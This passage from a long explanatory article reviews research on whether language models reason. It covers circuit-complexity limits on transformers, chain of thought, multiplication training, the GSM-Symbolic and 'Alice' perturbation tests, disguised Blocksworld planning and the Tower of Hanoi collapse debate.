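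Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that any problem a transformer can solve in one pass lies in TC⁰. They mainly assume that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. That is enough precision to point to any position in the text, but not to pack a long text into a single number. Some earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything relied on infinite precision. Real networks usually store each number in 16 or 32 bits regardless of input length, so the assumption is more generous than practice. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism, which also makes transformers efficient to train on a huge scale, and they suspect that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit.

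The proof rules out a particular task only if that task is known to lie outside TC⁰, which here depends on unproved conjectures. The class NC¹ allows circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but whose gates have only two inputs each. The cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹, so if a fixed number of rounds could solve it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal. Most researchers believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it. One pass also cannot always decide whether a conclusion follows from a long list of if-then rules, provided that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length).

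The limit also applies only to sufficiently long inputs. The theory lets inputs grow without bound, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that real models accept only a fixed maximum, such as 256,000 tokens. If each round of the faster cup method took two layers, 40 layers would be enough for a million swaps. A limit of this kind could therefore exist without ever affecting a model in use. Kolaitis and Sengupta also say that the way a proof models layer normalisation, a routine rescaling step, can drastically change what the network can compute.

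Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theorem does not rule out multiplying in a single pass, and the failures in *Faith and Fate* need another explanation.

### How written steps raise the limit

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two tasks that probably do lie outside TC⁰: evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime so that every value fits in one token. They proved that if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately must fail on some sufficiently long expressions, even if its width grows polynomially with their length.

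They then constructed a transformer with five layers that evaluates expressions of any length by writing out each step. Given 2 × (3 + 4), it would write 2 × 7 and then 14. Four layers were enough for the equations. This is consistent with the impossibility result because each written token becomes part of the next input, so later passes can build on earlier ones. A five-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can apply up to 5,000 layers in sequence.

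How much chain of thought helps depends on how much the model writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows which problems a transformer can solve as the number of written tokens grows with the input length *n*. The limits in the first two rows of the table again assume that certain complexity classes differ.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a suitable transformer can do |
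|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, so probably not the cup problem |
| About log *n* | Little more, and still not find paths in every one-way network |
| About *n* | Follow any system with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| About *n*² | Decide whether a path joins two points in a one-way network |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Solve exactly the problems in P |

In the proof, each written token stands for one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The transformer uses attention as the machine's memory, to look up what was written earlier. For the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal assumed an idealised form of attention and a slight change to layer normalisation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a related result for numbers of constant precision. With *T* written steps,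 a transformer can compute anything a circuit of *T* gates can, if the lists of numbers representing its tokens grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

The best-supported limit in this field therefore applies to training scale. Widening the network does not remove it, and adding layers only postpones the failure to longer inputs. Using more inference compute to write more tokens removes it in principle, but if the number of tokens needed is the square of the input length, a 1,000-token input requires a million written tokens, about four times the 256,000-token maximum mentioned above. Merrill and Sabharwal consider the general case, where the number can grow as any fixed power of the input length *n*, likely to be intractable in practice.

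These results concern what some setting of the parameters could do, so Feng and colleagues also tested whether training finds such settings. They trained small transformers on the two algebra tasks and two problems that dynamic programming solves, with a million examples per dataset. Models that had to answer immediately mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. More layers usually helped them, but accuracy dropped as the inputs grew. Three-layer models that wrote out their steps were almost perfect, even though some solutions ran to roughly 500 tokens. They also did well on expressions slightly longer than any in training.

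Dziri and colleagues concluded from GPT-3's failures that producing text in sequence is a fundamental obstacle that step-by-step solutions cannot remove. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion is too strong, at least for tasks with a clean written procedure and plenty of worked examples. The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of writing the steps, so neither directly refutes the other.

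### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

If a network can multiply without writing out its working, why do trained networks fail to do so? Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied this in a two-layer model, small enough to examine in detail. Its task was to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer from the last digit to the first.

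The middle digits are difficult because they depend on many products at once. In 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carry, or 4, so the answer is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten separate products, four in its own column and six that reach it through carries.

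Bai and colleagues compared ordinary training, in which the model sees only questions and answers, with two alternatives. In the first, the examples initially included the full working. The researchers removed eight tokens of it after every round of training until none was left, so the finished model went straight to the answer. In the second, the examples never included any working, but during training the model also had to predict the running sum for each digit's column, including the carry.

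| Training method | Layers | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 2 | About 1% |
| Questions and answers only | 12 | About 1% |
| Working shown, then gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Additional target for the running sum | 2 | 99% |

The researchers trained the models on about 80,000 of the roughly 81 million possible products of two four-digit numbers and tested them on held-out products, so the successful models can't have memorised the answers. In the model that reached 100%, the first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at different positions in the text, and the second layer retrieves the ones it needs for the next digit.

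With ordinary training, the model learned the digits at both ends first, much as Dziri and colleagues' analysis of easy digits would suggest. It never learned the fourth to seventh digits from the right. About 81% of its digits were correct, so partial credit would have made it look quite competent, even though it had no method for the middle digits. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, where small changes to the parameters no longer bring the model closer to the full solution.

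A better training signal fixed this sharp failure, while a larger model did not. The last two rows of the table rule out a ceiling in the architecture, because the same small network could do the task all along. The comparison between two and twelve layers looks like good evidence for a ceiling only when taken by itself. The claim that size does not help is also less secure than it looks. Bai and colleagues cite another group's fine-tuned model, with two billion parameters, as reaching a plateau at 95%, but that is far above 1%. Since the two groups trained their models differently, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from size.

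Researchers also disagree about why ordinary training fails. Bai and colleagues blame long-range dependencies between digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that these come from the way the computation is laid out. In the school method, each step needs only two digits and a carry, so if the layout keeps those together, the model has no long-range dependency to learn. Both explanations place the problem outside multiplication itself and imply that someone who knows the task can remove it. Neither offers a general remedy for tasks whose solution nobody has worked out in advance, and Bai and colleagues left finding one to future work.

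### A computation that grows with depth

In a more recent case, Koplow and colleagues tested strong models from 2026 on hidden logical formulas, and the models failed at great depth unless they could run code. Each term of the formula combines a switch with three of twelve data bits, and it equals 1 only when the switch and all three bits are on. There are 220 ways to choose three bits out of twelve, which is why a guess has a one-in-220 chance of being right. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of its terms equal 1. This is addition in GF(2), the arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

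Each of the 32 rows of bits comes with the formula's output. The next term, which is unknown, is switched on in every row, and all later terms are off. For each row, the solver has to work out whether an odd number of the known terms are 1. If six of them are 1 and the output is 1, for example, the unknown term must be 1, because six is even. After all 32 rows, the solver looks for the data bits that are on in every row where the unknown term is 1. With enough such rows, only the three correct bits remain.

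A simple program does this quickly, and the computation lies inside TC⁰, because it consists of checks for odd and even and tests of whether several bits are all on. The models could also reason at length. The theorem about single passes therefore cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did so badly at depth 127. Koplow and colleagues report that at depth 255, Sol gave one correct answer in a hundred and Opus gave none.

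Errors also did not carry over from one term to the next, since the researchers always supplied the correct earlier terms, but they could build up within the work for a single term. About half the known switches are on in any row, so a solver that checks every active term in all 32 rows makes about 240 checks at depth 15, 2,000 at depth 127 and 4,100 at depth 255. If any mistake ruins the answer, the two models' 3% success rate at depth 127 corresponds to an error in about 0.17% of checks. Apart from lucky guesses, the same error rate would give 66% success at depth 15, between the two models' actual scores, and 0.1% at depth 255. This estimate is rough because there were very few problems at depth 15 and the models may not have used this method. Still, it shows that a very low, constant error rate could produce most of the collapse, as the threshold reading would suggest.

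With a code interpreter, Sol solved 44 of the 46 problems it completed at depth 255 (its other four attempts ended in server errors), and Opus solved 49 of 50. The interpreter may have helped by executing code, by giving the models more turns to revise their answers, or by encouraging them to think in terms of programs. Koplow and colleagues tested these explanations on two smaller reasoning models from the Qwen3 family. After a model had solved one step with code, they left its program and the output in view, turned off execution and asked for the next term. Even with a correct program in view, the models scored 0.2% and 0.4% on their first attempts, no better than guessing, and up to three revisions didn't help.

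### Systems that write, loop and run code

The proved limit applies to the computation behind a single token. If a system can write intermediate results and read them back, its total computation can be as deep as its token budget allows. If it can also run programs, a few lines of code can start a loop of millions of steps that the model doesn't have to carry out itself. The theorem settles almost nothing about which problems such a system can solve. The limit matters more when developers want an immediate answer, or when a task would need more written steps than the budget permits.

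The theorem also cannot explain why reasoning models fail on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, because these models write thousands of tokens before answering. Errors in those tokens or a poor choice of method are more likely causes, and nobody has proved that either has a fixed minimum rate.

Models with access to tools still differ in ability. In Koplow and colleagues' experiments, small Qwen3 models without reasoning training did better when they could run code, but their accuracy still fell with depth. The 30-billion-parameter reasoning model often needed to run its program only once at depth 127, while the four-billion-parameter reasoning model needed several rounds of running the code, reading the result and correcting mistakes to solve the problem reliably.

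## Familiar problems with altered wording

Tests that use long multiplications or hidden formulas get harder as the problems grow. Other tests change only a problem's surface, such as the names, the numbers or the story, and keep it about as hard. If a model solves the original and fails the altered version, the length of the computation cannot easily explain the failure. Many sceptics therefore treat these tests as the best evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

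Such tests yield two measurements that people often mix up. The average drop is the gap between a model's score on the original questions and its mean score on the altered ones. The variation is how much its score changes from one altered version to the next. A model that always solves one wording of a problem and never solves an equivalent one averages 50%, as does a model that solves each wording half the time, but only the first model's success depends on the wording.

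### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. They then tested 25 models on these versions, with eight solved examples before each question.

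They also made harder versions by adding clauses. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call when the rate falls after ten minutes. The first added clause lowers the rate again after 25 minutes, and the second gives a discount on large bills. Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds a remark meant to have no bearing on the answer. The table gives some of the scores.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
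|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 53% | 41% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta) | 74% | 75% | 28% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct (Google) | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 95% | 92% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Only the column for new names and numbers covers problems whose structure is unchanged. Extra clauses add work, so they test length as well as novelty. Changing only the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which made little difference. The largest published drop, from 50% to 26% for the base version of Gemma 7B, is doubtful because the 26% figure and its margin of error are identical to those for the instruction-trained version.

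Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models cannot reason logically and instead try to replicate steps from their training data. They also doubted that more training data would help. Fine-tuning a small model, Phi-3.5, on questions with one extra clause slightly improved its scores on such questions but lowered its scores on questions with two extra clauses.

Mirzadeh and colleagues' interpretation implies a fixed limit, but some of their own results count against it. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall when the names and numbers changed. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did as well on problems with two extra clauses as on those with none. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that the o1 models were much stronger, perhaps because of better training data and post-training, but argued that irrelevant remarks still misled them, as they did the other models.

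### How much of the drop is chance

A score on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each question, independently of the others, its scores on different sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 percentage points. The best and worst of 50 such sets will typically be about 18 points apart. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found notable, but this is less than the spread expected from independent chance. The spread is smaller because the model nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others.

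The average drop has a similar problem. GPT-4o mini scored 95% on the original questions and averaged 91.7% over 50 sets of new ones, but chance could easily produce this drop of 3.3 points. The 95% comes from a single set of 100 questions and has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the drop is only about 1.5 standard errors. It looks enormous only if the 95% is treated as exact and the drop is compared with the standard error of the 91.7%, which is about 0.3 points.

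Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the original score as a known value, and Ivanova and colleagues argued for one that allows for error in both scores. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who truly understands a question will solve every version of it with new names, so an ideal reasoner's scores should not vary. They showed that Gemma 2 9B does not meet this standard, because it sometimes fails renamed versions of questions it had solved.

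The two sides agree on the numbers but disagree about whether a system that makes random mistakes can still be reasoning. A student who understands every question but slips on one in 20 would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points across sets of 100, compared with 1.9 for GPT-4o. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe people very rarely make such mistakes on simple arithmetic, especially with pen and paper, but they did not measure how often.

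In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the original open models. Their statistical model gives each template its own level of difficulty, so it does not count 50 variants of one question as 50 independent pieces of evidence. In this analysis, eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new questions. The other 12 may also have done worse, but by too little to detect with only 100 original questions for comparison.

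Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contain larger numbers. The share of numbers below a given size is up to 12 percentage points lower in the new questions. To check for trouble with arithmetic, Mirzadeh and colleagues had extracted the calculations from Gemma 2 9B Instruct's answers. Of these, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by a little over two points, about a quarter of this model's drop. Number size matters more for other models. When Długosz and colleagues took it into account, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

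The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote Python code and an interpreter did the calculations, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop persisted when the solved examples were reworded, but disappeared when each example began by listing the known quantities and the target, which suggests that the model had trouble tracking what each number referred to. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, a model trained for mathematics, did worse only with the original style of solved examples, and larger numbers explained little of their drop. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for these two models' results except patterns learned in training.

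These drops therefore give some support to Mirzadeh and colleagues' hypothesis for two small models of 2024, but their claim about language models in general does not follow. Długosz and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Among the stronger models of 2024, the average drop was already close to zero or too small to distinguish from chance. These models differed from the weaker ones in size, data and post-training, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences closed the gap. The templates are also public now, so a newer model that does well on them may have been trained on questions of exactly this form.

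### Remarks that should not matter

The drops on GSM-NoOp are far too large to be due to chance. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The intended answer for his total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Solved examples did not reliably prevent the mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved versions of the same question without the remark, then asked the version with it. Some models did no better than before, while others, which were weaker on the ordinary questions, improved a great deal. Examples whose correct solutions ignored a remark did not help Llama 3 8B either.

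But a reader may reasonably suspect that a remark in a school problem is there for a purpose. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, an online post, tested whether this explains the drops. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new remarks for GSM-Symbolic questions, which produced 945 usable items. On the full set, models did about as badly as in 2024. The post then narrowed the set to the 117 items whose remarks GPT-5.5 labeled truly irrelevant. On these, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored at most two points below their results without remarks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

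The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because the version tested was the one current when Mirzadeh and colleagues published, so neither training scale nor new methods can have improved it. If its drop disappears on clear questions, unclear questions caused much of the original drop.

The filter may have hidden a real weakness. If a remark tempts one model to use it, another model may label it ambiguous, so the filter could have removed exactly the remarks that cause mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6, which also labeled the remarks, kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two often disagreed. With only 117 questions, the test could also miss a true drop of three or four points. Some of the original failures are clearly mistakes. For example, when a question gave today's prices, mentioned that they were 10% lower last year and asked what a customer should pay now, o1-preview subtracted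 the 10%.

A human control group could settle much of this. If most people also subtract the small kiwis, the question is unclear and the models' answers don't show a defect. If people answer 190 and models answer 185, the models are misreading something that people understand. The group would have to answer both the original and the altered questions to show whether people's scores fall as far as the models' do. Repeating the test with several variants would also show how often people slip on equivalent questions, a figure missing from the dispute over random mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested no students, though they wrote that a grade-school student with real understanding would not vary as much as the models do when only names change.

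### Alice's brothers and sisters

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a much shorter problem, called the "Alice in Wonderland" problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

They wrote four variants with different small numbers and tested every model on each one at least 30 times. Most models did badly. Across the variants and several ways of asking for an answer, GPT-4o averaged 59% correct, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. The others averaged below 40%, and some never answered correctly.

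These averages combine variants with very different results. GPT-4 was almost always right on the variant with four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong on the one with four sisters and one brother. It attempted each variant 60 times, so the kind of sampling error that undermines the GSM-Symbolic results cannot explain the difference. Nezhurina and colleagues themselves note that GSM-Symbolic gives no conclusive evidence of a breakdown in strong models such as GPT-4o.

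To find out which part of the problem caused the trouble, they kept the opening sentence and changed the question.

| Question | Answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | Alice's brothers | Understanding the family |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | Brothers plus sisters | Adding the two numbers |
| How many girls are there in total? | Sisters plus one | Counting Alice as a girl |
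| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | Sisters plus one | Counting Alice among her brother's sisters |

Models that failed badly on the last question did well on the other three, and their scores varied little between variants. This is good evidence that they could read the numbers, add them and recognise Alice as a girl. They lacked a reliable way to combine these abilities when the question took the brother's point of view. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise the same structure in different instances.

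Two features of the design make the variation harder to interpret. The researchers describe the variants as differing in their numbers, but word order differs too: two variants mention the sisters first and two mention the brothers first. GPT-4's best and worst variants differ in this order, so it may be part of the cause. The other feature is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable next token. At the value used here, 0.1, a model that gives one token a 60% probability and another 40% will pick the second less than 2% of the time. A slight preference can therefore look like complete success or failure. The researchers report that other settings did not change the main pattern, but scores near zero and 100% are still better evidence of which answer a model is more likely to give than of how much more likely that answer is.

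Exposure to the problem helped models mainly on its original variants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, about a month after the researchers published the problem, and solved nearly every variant. Its success rate fell sharply on a new version with both Alice and her brother Bob. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples made from the original template. Its success rate rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original variants, but it still did poorly on the version with Bob.

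The fine-tuning experiment fits the coverage reading well and shows that practice alone can produce Claude's pattern of results, though not that Claude had such practice. Anthropic would have had only a few weeks to include the problem in training, and the researchers present leakage as a hypothesis.

### What reasoning models changed

The original problem could have been in newer models' training data, so Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on versions less likely to have appeared there. One version replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends and states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else. The table compares average scores on six variants of this problem with scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students.

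| Reasoning model | AIME 2024 | Problem about Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 59% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 70% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 53% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 42% | 15% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 73% | 0.3% |

The largest conventional models averaged well below 20% on this problem and two harder ones. One of them was DeepSeek-V3, which the company used to make DeepSeek-R1. Both have 671 billion parameters, so size cannot explain R1's improvement over V3. Such improvement did not require practice on family puzzles either, because s1.1-32B trained only on a small set of unrelated worked solutions and did far better than conventional models about 20 times its size. The likely cause is training to write out longer reasoning, together with the extra inference compute this uses. Among reasoning models, larger ones also tended to score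 higher, but R1-distilled Qwen 32B is a striking exception.

Average scores improved more than consistency across variants. DeepSeek-R1 and most of the other open reasoning models still did very well on some variants and badly on others. But OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the problem about friends and the two harder ones, and their scores varied only slightly. That counts against a fixed limit, unless these models had seen similar problems in training, which the researchers could not rule out. o3-mini dates from January 2025, so these results do not cover the leading models of 2026.

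Nezhurina and colleagues believe that adults, and arguably children, can solve the original problem easily. That seems plausible, but their main comparisons include no human scores. People might also forget to count Alice, perhaps more often in some variants than in others. The researchers acknowledge that their variants are not diverse enough. With only four to six variants, a single unusual one can change an average considerably.

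### Stacking blocks under other names

Planning tests ask for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. In Blocksworld, a standard test, blocks stand in towers on a table, and the planner may move only one block at a time, from the top of a tower. Shojaee and colleagues included ordinary block stacking among their puzzles. PlanBench, a set of planning tests by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, also includes Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version that keeps the rules but gives the actions and objects meaningless names. The new names make no difference to a conventional planning program, which uses only the rules, but a model that relies on what it has read about stacking blocks should do much worse.

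Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, summarise the debate that followed. Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models cannot simulate how actions change a situation and instead retrieve roughly correct answers from memory. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that models can help with planning, for example by suggesting ideas to a conventional planner, but cannot produce correct plans on their own because they have no internal model of the world.

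More recent models have made the broad version of this claim hard to defend. Bohnet and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Corrêa and colleagues in which GPT-5 matched LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on standard tests. The leading models solved Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks and produced valid plans of up to 1,194 steps. When Corrêa and colleagues disguised the names, the models kept much of their ability.

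In April 2026, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro on more thoroughly disguised puzzles. They rewrote each puzzle as an abstract graph, a set of points joined by links, with rules for changing the links. The description no longer mentioned the towers, the table or the familiar advice to clear whatever lies on top. The model received the rules, one solved example and a new problem.

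Most of the puzzles have a simple best solution. For each block in the goal tower, the planner removes everything above it, which takes two actions per block, and then puts it in place, which takes two more for every goal block except the lowest. The shortest plan therefore has

2 × (blocks to clear away) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

actions. With three goal blocks lying under two, none and three other blocks, that makes 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14. Gemini 3 Pro still has to work out the towers from a shuffled list of facts about which block is on which.

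With ordinary names, the model found shortest plans for puzzles with more than 100 goal blocks. In the disguised version, it began to fail occasionally at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently beyond 150. When the researchers increased the height, the number of towers and the number of goal blocks together, errors again began at smaller sizes in the disguised version, but the largest puzzle the model solved was a disguised one.

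The disguise made Gemini 3 Pro less reliable, but the model still solved much larger puzzles than it should have if it had only retrieved familiar plans about blocks. The gap has therefore narrowed without closing. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that puzzles in the form of graphs are much rarer in training data, which would fit the coverage reading. They also find signs in the model's written reasoning that it simulates the moves step by step, so inference compute probably accounts for part of the progress since the early tests. Because the puzzles form a single series of rising difficulty, the results give little information about how much success varies between equivalent puzzles of the same size.

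Someone who shares Kambhampati's view can still object that these puzzles need little planning. Each tower contains at most one goal block, so a fixed routine solves every puzzle, and the model may have learned that routine in training. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the order of moves mattered more, the model solved about as many puzzles as before, roughly 58%. But its valid plans were about 25–35% longer than necessary, and it found a shortest plan for only 10% of the puzzles. It found one for only 21% of the simpler puzzles, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that successful plans were always optimal.

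Following a learned routine through hundreds of moves on a new puzzle takes more than retrieving a stored plan, because the model must keep track of how each move changes the towers. The objection is stronger against the claim that the model can find a good strategy for an unfamiliar problem. A human comparison would help here too. Bohnet and colleagues remark that people easily spot a block in a physical tower but struggle to picture one from a jumbled list of relations. If people also make more mistakes once the blocks become abstract links, a model's lower reliability when the wording is changed in the same way doesn't by itself show that it lacks a general ability to plan.

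## Tower of Hanoi and the collapse of reasoning models

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that leading reasoning models scored close to zero on block stacking and three other puzzles once the puzzles passed a certain size. Researchers have argued since then about whether this collapse came from the models or from the test. In 2026, however, Gemini 3 Pro could plan moves for more than a hundred blocks.

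The team used puzzles because it distrusted the usual mathematics tests. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 AIME, although human contestants did better on the newer one, so the older questions may have leaked into the training data. Puzzles can also be made any size, and a simulator can check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where accuracy fell to about zero |
|---|---|---|---|
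| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg without placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty cell, moving only forwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents over a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
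| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks from two stacks into one | Roughly proportional to *n* | 30 blocks at the latest |

Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, with their non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The simulators accepted any legal solution, even one with more moves than necessary, but an attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move.

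On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Giving the ordinary models extra attempts, until they had used as many tokens as the reasoning models, closed the gap on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, but not on the medium-sized puzzles. On the largest puzzles, both kinds scored zero no matter how much inference compute they used within the budget. Longer reasoning therefore let models solve somewhat larger puzzles, but they still failed once the puzzles grew large enough.

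The researchers also searched Claude's chains of thought for complete solutions and ran each one through the simulators. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually found the correct solution late, after several wrong ones. Past the point of collapse, the chains contained no correct solutions.

As puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought, but near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they unexpectedly began to write shorter ones, though most were still far below the token budget. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took this decline as a sign of a limit on how far inference compute can scale, because the models left available tokens unused.

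### Mistakes on moves the models could already make

In another experiment, the researchers put the standard recursive method for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the others on top of it. The models did no better, and their accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks, even though following a method should take much less computation than discovering one.

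Critics replied that the models already knew this famous method, so supplying it added nothing. Shojaee and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less well known, and again saw no real improvement. But this second test doesn't separate carrying out a solution from finding one, because the method they supplied is a backtracking search, which tries each possible move in turn and goes back when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to explore dead ends.

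The position of the first wrong move is more informative than the final score. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with twelve disks it sometimes went wrong before move 50. The shortest solutions to these two puzzles begin with the same 1,023 moves, because moving twelve disks starts with moving the top ten to the third peg. If the model was following the standard method, it failed on moves it had made correctly in the smaller puzzle. Chance may explain part of this, since even a model with a constant error rate would sometimes fail early and sometimes late.

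The results for eight disks are similar but harder to explain by chance. The first 127 moves are the seven-disk solution with two pegs swapped, and models solved Hanoi puzzles of roughly that length more than half the time. If their error rate had stayed the same, about half of their eight-disk attempts would have got past move 127. Instead, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. Apart from the swapped pegs, the extra disk doesn't change these early moves, yet the models became less accurate almost from the start.

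So accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi falls more steeply than a constant error rate could explain, at least partly because step accuracy falls too. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure, in which Qwen3-4B, a small model working without a chain of thought, attempted a seven-disk tower. It made 22 legal moves, tried to place disk 5 on disk 3, continued with invalid moves, and reported at move 63 that it had finished. Seven disks take at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six.

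Some critics blamed the collapse on sampling, the partly random way a model picks each token, because a long list of moves gives it many chances to introduce an error. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi at temperature zero, where it always picks its most probable token. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with sampling it had solved 18.2% of eight-disk towers and collapsed at nine. Randomness therefore did not cause the collapse, but the test doesn't rule out that small errors accumulated, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

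The researchers say that the models collapsed at roughly the same points without sampling. That is hard to reconcile with their own Blocks World result, where R1 solved 44.1% of four-block puzzles with sampling and none without it.

### Room for the answer

Lawsen (2025) published a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days. Anthropic's model Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen thought it deserved to be first author, but the preprint server's rules did not allow this. Lawsen later described the rebuttal as a joke that had gone viral. Its objections are still worth checking because other critics took them up and Shojaee and colleagues changed their paper in response.

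One objection is that the answers were too long to write down. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes ten tokens, which gives the following lengths.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for one list of moves | Share of the 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

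No model could have passed with 13 disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues removed these sizes from the revised paper. The 12-disk case remains doubtful because the prompt asked models to list every move in both their thinking and their answer, and two copies would take about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the token budget. But accuracy had already collapsed at eight or nine disks, where a single list uses less than a tenth of the budget.

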